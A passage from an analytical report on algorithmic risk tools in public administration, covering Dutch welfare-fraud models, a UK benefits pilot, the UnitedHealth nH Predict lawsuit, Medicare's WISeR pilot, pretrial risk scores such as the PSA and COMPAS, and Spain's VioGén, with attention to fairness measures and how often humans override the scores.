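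Staff could disagree with either model. Toeslagen's officials could approve a flagged application, but they did so without knowing why it had been flagged. Smart Check showed the reasons for its flags, and the city trained staff not to rely on it too much. Neither arrangement fully replaces a right for applicants to contest their selection. Parents could dispute a debt from Toeslagen, but they could hardly dispute the reason for the investigation when they had no way of learning that a model had selected them. In both cases, an official could truthfully say that a person had made the decision, which also matters in European law on automated decisions.

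The greatest difference was in effective control. Toeslagen's leaders could retrain the model or switch it off, and did both. But the division kept no records of the model's training before March 2016, and its staff had no good measure of how many innocent people the model flagged in each group. The public learned how the model worked only after it was out of use. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) records that the government released the model's documentation in November 2021, at parliament's request.

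Before the pilot, Amsterdam defined success as less bias and fewer investigations, with more of them justified, so when the results came in, de Koning could argue for more time but not that the model had worked. The city also gave journalists the code during development. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on those records itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse had spent more than a year fighting for similar material in other investigations.

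Good procedure alone probably would not have stopped the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The childcare scandal had brought down a government less than three years earlier, so he had good reason to take that criticism seriously. Stopping was also practically easy, because the city still had caseworkers who could resume the screening.

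The Participation Council had asked for the same outcome 20 months earlier, and the city had overruled it. City councillors had even less influence, since they learned of the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. A few officials and one politician held power over Smart Check, and they used that power well once they saw bad figures.

More capable software would have helped little in the childcare case, and could have done harm. A model better at finding incorrect applications would have found more missing signatures, and Toeslagen would have demanded full repayment from more families. In Amsterdam, a better model might have flagged fewer innocent people, but its developers would still have had to choose between the measures of fairness and rely on past investigators' sometimes subjective opinions about which cases deserved investigation.

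### Did the decision make selection fairer?

After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers. While developing the model, the city had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups that fared worse in the pilot, so dropping the model did not remove the bias. The decision probably spared some innocent people, because the model had led to more investigations without being noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate.

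Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", since many of the objections to Smart Check also apply to the manual process. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She wanted the city to focus on the rising cost of living and the amount of paperwork recipients face.

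Rejecting a biased model is reasonable even when the alternative is also biased, particularly if the model is no more accurate. Measuring staff bias and then doing nothing about it is harder to defend. Amsterdam could keep checking a sample of caseworkers' decisions as it checked Smart Check's, without using any model to select people.

People still disagree about such models. Amnesty opposes any use of AI in decisions of this kind, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Hilde Weerts, the researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds the question difficult. She thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely, because one can only really establish it after it has happened. She suggests it might be better to prevent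 fraud in the first place. De Zwart proposed instead building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, where a false positive would mean that someone receives an unnecessary letter.

### A British trial

In 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model to help its staff choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make every decision about a claimant's money. The department credits its existing reviews with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments. It is keeping some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system, presumably so that dishonest claimants cannot avoid them.

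The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. This figure is for reviews in general, not those the new model selects, and a good model could raise it. The group also reported that the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad.

The department's most senior official, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Outsiders could hold the department to that only if they knew what it expects. The department could publish both a target for the share of reviews that find an error and the number of mistaken selections in each group, without revealing the criteria it wants to keep secret.

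## Algorithms that limit medical care in American health insurance

The Dutch and British fraud-risk models flag claimants for staff to examine. In American health insurance, a prediction can also influence when staff re-examine a patient's case, and so how soon the insurer stops paying for care. The best-known example is nH Predict. The insurer UnitedHealth Group uses this tool, through its subsidiary naviHealth, for elderly patients who have left hospital but are not yet ready to go home.

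These patients are covered by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage instead. Under this option, the government pays a private insurer to provide their benefits, and the insurer keeps more of the money if it spends less on care. Private plans often require prior authorization, so the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 1.8 prior authorization decisions per Medicare Advantage member in 2023, against 0.01 per person in traditional Medicare. In January 2026 the government began a pilot called WISeR, which extends prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states and pays private companies a share of the savings.

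### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that relies on sworn statements, describes the tool's predictions. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, and how much physical function she will regain there. It also estimates how much therapy she will have, what help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to hospital.

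The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against the company describes a tool that is consistent with a learned model. Citing the health news site STAT, the complaint says the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients.

How long earlier patients stayed is only a proxy for how long they needed to stay. If some went home early because their insurers stopped paying, their records show short stays. The predictions of a model trained on those records would reflect what insurers were willing to pay for as well as how fast people recover. Similarly, the health-risk score that used cost as a proxy for need reflected who had received expensive care. naviHealth may have corrected for this, but the plaintiffs will struggle to check because the court has not made the company hand over the tool's data or rules.

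### From a predicted stay to the last day of payment

About 2,000 care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, and 122 medical directors, who are doctors, work for naviHealth. By the company's account, a stay in a nursing home proceeds like this:

1. nH Predict produces a report that includes an estimated length of stay.
2. A care coordinator sets a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for cover. The tool helps with the choice of date, but the coordinator's clinical judgement settles it.
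3. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may approve care but may not refuse it.
4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records, without relying on nH Predict, and decides whether cover continues.

If the medical director refuses, the patient receives a notice with the date payment will end, which can be only days away. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that she learned on 14 September 2023 that her cover would stop on the 16th, while a metal frame still held her leg immobile.

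Even in this version, the prediction can affect when payment ends. In a hypothetical example, two patients are recovering at the same speed, but the tool predicts a 14-day stay for one and a 24-day stay for the other. If coordinators schedule each review two days before the predicted discharge, the first patient faces a possible refusal on day 12 and the second on day 22. This can happen even if the medical directors never see either prediction. However, a review can also result in more days of care, and Medicare requires regular assessments whether or not an insurer uses software.

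The plaintiffs allege a much stricter policy. They say employees had to keep nursing home stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool predicted, and that naviHealth disciplined or dismissed those who did not. The target comes from STAT's reporting. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, dates the target to 2023 and traces it to naviHealth's internal documents.

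For a single patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each. That is 1,000 days in total, which leaves a margin of 10 days. If three patients each need an extra week, they use 21 days, and the coordinator can meet the target only if others leave early. If the predictions were right on average, quick recoveries would largely offset slow ones. But if the predictions were usually too short, the coordinator could meet the target only by sending more patients to the medical directors for refusal.

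### What each side says about Gene Lokken's care

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He spent weeks inactive in a nursing home while the bones healed, and then started physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His family appealed without success. They allege that they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later, and that the company never looked at the therapist's notes describing his weakness.

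UnitedHealth denies that it ignored the notes. It also cites Medicare's rules, which cover nursing home care only for patients who need skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A patient can therefore be very unwell and still not qualify.

The families of two dead patients brought the case in November 2023, and more plaintiffs have joined since. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) responded to their allegations paragraph by paragraph. The main points have very different standing:

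| Point | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion | Complaint | UnitedHealth admits it |
| UnitedHealth covered Lokken's care from 1 to 20 July 2022 | Complaint | UnitedHealth admits it |
| Outside reviewers can reverse a refusal and restore benefits | Complaint | UnitedHealth admits it |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction | STAT's reporting, repeated in the complaint | UnitedHealth denies it |
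| Staff who departed from the prediction faced discipline or dismissal | STAT's reporting, repeated in the complaint | UnitedHealth denies it |
| Appeals reverse more than 90 per cent of refusals | Complaint, "upon information and belief" | UnitedHealth denies it |
| UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled from 2019 to 2022 | 2024 Senate investigation | The court cited it in March 2026 |

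"Upon information and belief" is a lawyer's phrase for something the plaintiffs think is true but can't yet prove.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs derived this number from the share of appealed refusals that they believe are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and that UnitedHealth can therefore wrongly refuse care at little cost. But the 0.2 per cent figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

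The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published better figures in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 for admission to a skilled nursing facility. The insurers denied 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

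Out of every 1,000 refusals, then, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If the other 820 refusals, which nobody tested, were all correct, about 17 per cent of the 1,000 were wrong, but if they were all mistaken, 99 per cent were. The reversal rate cannot narrow this range because it covers only people who chose to challenge the result, as does the figure for Australian aged care reviews. The plaintiffs' figures make the range wider, since only two patients in 1,000 would have appealed.

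A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have supplied a missing record, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth contesting. None of these percentages measures the accuracy of nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need. Finding its error rate would require comparing the predicted stays with the stays patients turned out to need.

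The named plaintiffs won far fewer than 90 per cent of their appeals. When an insurer ends cover during a stay, the patient can appeal to an independent organisation contracted by Medicare. By the plaintiffs' own account, these reviewers rejected appeals from Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. They granted Kell's first appeal, but UnitedHealth had sent her another refusal the day before, and she lost the next round. People who win have less reason to sue, so these cases are no more representative than the reversals. But they suggest that appeals against the end of a stay may go quite differently from appeals about admission.

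A reversal rate of 95 per cent is still alarming. The inspector general concluded that some patients initially did not get care they needed, and was concerned about the people who never appealed. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the inspector general's office also plans to examine a sample of case files. That could show how many refusals were wrong, which cannot be determined by counting appeals.

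### High refusal rates with and without the tool

The 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rate for skilled nursing homes increased ninefold, according to an account of the investigation in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025). naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' theory. But the insurer started using naviHealth's staff, procedures and software at the same time, and the pandemic began during this period, so the cause can't be determined from the increase alone.

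According to the inspector general's figures, naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing home admission and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers did the work themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's refusals when patients appealed. These figures may not be further evidence against nH Predict, because UnitedHealth has stated under oath that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month the figures cover, and that medical directors never relied on it to refuse requests. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by the care providers' association LeadingAge, contradicts this account and maintains that naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine both admissions and the length of stays.

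naviHealth's highest refusal rates are for other kinds of facility. It turned down 73 per cent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 per cent of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, and the court accepted this because the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it.

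If the company's account is true, naviHealth refused most of these requests without using nH Predict. The software would then not be the cause of many of the refusals, though the company would still be responsible for them. A regulator that banned only the software might not help patients much.

### What the court has ordered

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes his explanation that the court "need only review insurance documents to resolve these claims". UnitedHealth's policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, so the court will examine who made the decisions rather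 than whether Lokken needed more therapy.

The company tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. The court refused. In March 2026, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to a broad range of documents. UnitedHealth must produce:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
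- performance reviews and pay information for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care
- the savings on care after hospital that it expected from buying naviHealth
- records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the names of the board's members

The company may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs can still investigate what managers wanted from the predictions and how they treated staff, but will find it much harder to establish whether the predictions were any good. In a dispute about who made the decisions, the documents on staff are probably more useful than the code. The public may have to wait for a trial to see them, because the material will not be publicly available, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary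 by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone in the same position, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

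Other insurers face similar suits. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces one based on nearly identical facts. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one claim a second. If that is true, having a doctor sign each refusal was a weak safeguard.

### Medicare's own experiment with prior authorization

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to last six years and covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, electrical nerve stimulators, some knee operations and skin substitutes for wounds. More than 18,600 people in Washington State used these services through traditional Medicare in 2024,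 according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office.

A doctor can send a request to the area's private contractor either directly or through one of Medicare's regular claims processors, according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse*. An algorithm screens each request, and a licensed clinician must sign every refusal. CMS emphasises that clinicians have the final say. Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* lists "algorithmic-derived decision logic" among the permitted technologies, alongside AI and machine learning, so a contractor could presumably use a simple rule-based system.

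The agency argues that some of this care is wasteful or inappropriate. Patients gain nothing from an unnecessary operation, and taxpayers pay for it. According to the Society of Interventional Radiology's *Get wise about WISeR*, the agency also argues that the pilot will improve on Medicare's existing approval process. There is good reason to want some check, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure and so rewards them for doing more.

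The pilot counters this incentive with an opposite one. According to *Medicare's mixed message for spine and orthopedic practices* in Becker's Spine Review, the contractors receive a share of "averted expenditures", the spending they prevent. Suppose a contractor's share is 10 per cent and a procedure costs $2,000 (invented figures). Refusing the request earns the contractor $200 if the patient never has the procedure, while approving it adds nothing to the savings. Contract terms could offset this, for instance by fining the contractor more than $200 for each refusal reversed on appeal. Without such terms, the contractor makes money from refusing necessary care as well as unnecessary care.

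Researchers could not tell from a fall in the use of these services alone whether the pilot was preventing unnecessary care or blocking care that patients needed. Suppose the pilot reduced the number of spinal injections in an area from 1,000 to 850 a year (invented figures), and 200 of the original 1,000 were unnecessary. The 150 injections it prevented might all have been unnecessary, or they might all have been for patients in pain who would have benefited. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients, or have independent doctors read their files without knowing which requests the contractor had refused.

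The total also wouldn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the approval requirement. Prior authorization tends to reduce the use of a service even when people do all the reviewing, because some doctors decide that the paperwork isn't worth it and never send a request for anyone, or any algorithm, to review. Other patients may just have their injection later. CMS could isolate the effect of AI by running the same approval process in comparable areas with and without the software. It could isolate the effect of payment by paying some contractors a flat fee per review and others a share of savings.

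Cantwell's office has also collected complaints, including one that the programme refused care "with no explanation". Like the Australian complaints about aged care, these are not evidence of how common the problem is. But even if unexplained refusals are rare, they are a serious defect, because the doctor can't tell whether to send another document, appeal or try a different treatment. WISeR also came at an odd time, since several large private insurers had promised in 2025 to require prior authorization for fewer services, after years of reports that it caused delays and wrongful refusals.

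### Predictions, targets and payment

A refusal changes what happens to a patient, but it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from software. nH Predict influences at least the timing of reviews, and if the plaintiffs are right, it largely determined when payment ended. WISeR's approval requirement could reduce the use of the services even without an algorithm.

Staff can officially override both systems. A naviHealth coordinator may set a different review date or approve more days, and no refusal is valid in either programme without a clinician. Whether clinicians exercise their own judgement depends on how much time they have, what information they see and what happens to them if they disagree. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation, and a coordinator with a 1 per cent target would have another reason to accept it. The performance reviews that UnitedHealth must hand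 over may show whether such a target existed and, if so, how managers enforced it.

Patients can appeal, and those who appeal to get into a nursing home usually win, but the process often takes too long. Patients appealing for a place in a long-term hospital or rehabilitation facility usually wait five or six days in an ordinary hospital, which exposes them to infections and falls, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). Someone already in a nursing home must leave during an appeal or risk a bill she can't afford. A successful appeal may also cover only the period in dispute, as Kell discovered.

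UnitedHealth's leaders effectively control nH Predict. They own the company that makes it, have a board to review it, and say they stopped coordinators from using it for admissions. By Lazar's test, the tool therefore does not hold power itself. CMS has similar control over WISeR because it chose the services and the payment terms. It has less control over private insurers while it lacks good data on them. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect details of each request, including which contractor handled it, but CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

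The payment terms are probably the most important source of power in both programmes. Both these terms and high refusal rates also exist where nH Predict is not used. The inspector general found that for-profit plans refused requests for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation more often than non-profit plans, and suggested that financial incentives may play a part, although the two kinds of plan may have different patients. Financial incentives do not explain everything, because all 19 insurers keep more if they spend less, yet their refusal rates for nursing homes ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent. Managers evidently have a lot of freedom in how they respond to these incentives.

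A prediction lets an executive who wants shorter stays give staff a number for every patient and measure how far they depart from it, instead of only asking them to be stricter. If STAT's reporting is correct, the target for staying close to that number turned an estimate into something close to a rule, and managers could have abolished the target without changing the software.

A more accurate model might spare some patients an early review, especially if its developers trained it on how people fared after going home rather than on how long they stayed. More capable AI could also read a patient's whole file in seconds, and a WISeR contractor could use it to spot a missing scan report. The contractor could then ask the doctor for the report or refuse the coverage request. The contractor receives a share of averted expenditures, and only a refusal can add to them.

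## Risk scores in criminal courts, where judges can ignore the number

If the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth are right, its care coordinators could lose their jobs for departing from a predicted length of stay. Judges have much more freedom to depart from a prediction. Many American courts give them a risk score for each defendant, but RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* explains that jurisdictions generally cannot make judges follow the accompanying recommendation. Courts are therefore a good place to test whether a score gains power merely by reaching the person who decides.

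Most of the evidence concerns the first decision after an arrest, when a judge may release the defendant on a promise to return to court, demand cash bail (money the defendant must deposit to get out) or, in some places, order detention. Other scores inform sentencing.

### Nine facts and a local matrix

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It considers the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the points for each fact, so anyone can work out a score by hand. Take a hypothetical man of 22, arrested for a nonviolent offence, who has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction:

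| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| No missed hearings, felonies, violence or jail sentences | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 6 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 3 | 4 |

A third calculation determines whether he gets a warning flag for violence, and he does not. Each jurisdiction then uses its own matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, scores of 3 and 4 put him at risk level 3. If he were 23, he would have two fewer points toward his new-arrest score, and the same record would put him at level 2.

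The PSA is a very simple learned model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers. But local officials write the matrix, so they decide what a score of 4 should mean for a defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that a matrix should never include detention or financial conditions, but the matrix in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommended cash bail for some defendants during the trial described below.

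COMPAS, a better-known tool, also seems to be close to a weighted sum. Its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works, so outsiders have had to reconstruct it.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that among defendants who had no new arrest, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk rating. The company, then called Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true. As an invented example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and in both groups police rearrest 60 per cent of those with a high rating and 20 per cent of those with a low one. The ratings are calibrated, meaning that they indicate the same risk in each group. If the overall rearrest rate is 50 per cent in the first group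 and 30 per cent in the second, 750 people in the first group must have high ratings, against 250 in the second. The tool therefore gives a high rating to 300 of the 500 people in the first group who have no new arrest (60 per cent), but to only 100 of the 700 in the second (14 per cent). As with Amsterdam's welfare model, no formula can generally satisfy both measures of fairness when the underlying rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

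### What judges did when the scores arrived

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before trial in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

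The economist Alex Albright later used a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. They were responding to the state's official suggestion about what to do with the number.

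Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for diversion, a sentence that avoids jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, two groups that differed little except in the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for it.

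The policy achieved little overall. Heavier sentences for high scorers offset lighter ones for low scorers, so the incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the explanation is that young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

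*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania have overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020.

### Two trials that hid the score

An override rate alone cannot show how much power a score has, because a judge who agrees with it might have made the same decision without it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues addressed this in two randomised trials of the PSA. In Dane County, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge in only about half. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The second trial covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from a written file without a hearing.

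The percentages in this table are shares of all cases in each group, calculated from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge's decision | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
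| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Any disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places, showing judges the score reduced disagreement by about 6 percentage points. That difference matters, especially to someone who goes home instead of to jail, but the judges would have made most of their decisions the same way without the score.

The direction of the effect varied by place. The recommendations in Dane County were generally harsher than the judge's decisions, while those in Utah were much more lenient than the judges' decisions there. In Dane County, about a quarter of cases ended in cash bail, with or without the score. In Utah, the share of people whom judges released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 per cent.

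The score did not make the Dane County decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Whether the Utah judges did better with the score depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. The PSA can't settle this because it estimates what a defendant will do if released, not whether bail would make a difference.

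Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research up to 2025 and concluded that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. This is good evidence against automation bias among judges, though nearly all of it comes from the United States and concerns only a few tools.

### Judges who override badly

Judges' freedom to override a risk score helps defendants and the public only if judges use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had developed its own algorithm, which recommended detention only for the highest-risk defendants. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting about 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations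 to detain. The recommendations still affected their decisions, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

The researchers wanted to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look bad just for being lenient. As with a lender's rejected applicants, nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes.

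The study found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 per cent increase. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose which recommendations to override.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They made good use of information it lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges paid too much attention to things like an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while awaiting trial.

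### The case for following the model

The best-known estimate of what courts could gain from a model comes from New York City. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases and simulated using it to decide whom to release. They estimated that the city could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The model could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

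Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. Even a model that imitated the judges' decisions would have reduced crime, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

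If this is right, human discretion does the harm, and judges should defer to the model more. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Judges were trying only to prevent missed hearings and new offences, as the law required.
- Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, which random assignment makes plausible.
- The researchers' guesses about people whom even lenient judges jailed were close enough. They tried several.
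- Courts would follow the model, which real judges have seldom done.

Stevenson and Doleac question the first of these. If bail judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers, some of their apparent errors are deliberate choices, and the possible gains are smaller. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions where they make those mistakes would be an improvement, but whether to replace every decision depends on one's policy preferences.

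The Dane County trial tested the PSA together with a harsh local matrix, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at equal release rates. This difference may explain why the Dane County recommendations did worse than the judge, which seems to contradict Kleinberg's result. A score can rank defendants well and still do harm if officials set the threshold for bail too low.

More recent evidence from Texas supports Kleinberg's point about consistency. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston. They set aside the decisions that no good simple model could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases. For 17 of the magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions, on topics such as age and pending cases, predicted at least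 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. But the rules differed between magistrates. Each magistrate reached the same outcome in similar cases 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

A defendant in Houston may already face a crude formula that varies with who is on duty. When the researchers read a sample of files for decisions that did not fit, they found errors in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that judges had mentioned but the database lacked. A model using the same database would have missed all of these.

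Judges therefore have a fairly strong reason to defer to risk scores in bail decisions, at least where the law makes risk the only question and someone has tested the tool against local judges. The reason is much weaker in sentencing, because judges may legitimately consider blame, punishment and youth as well as the chance of another offence.

### Police and job centres

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire with her answers, and the software calculates her risk of further violence. The result guides how closely the police protect her, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

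Spanish police officers keep the risk score VioGén calculates about 95 per cent of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times a similar figure, in a report carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that the decision is effectively "being left to an algorithm".

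That conclusion is stronger than the override rate supports. Nobody has randomly withheld the score from officers, as Imai's team did with judges, so we don't know how often officers would have chosen the same level without it. Officers also affect the score through their answers to the questionnaire. Still, their 5 per cent override rate is far below the rates for judges, even though officers are supposed to raise the score when the evidence warrants it.

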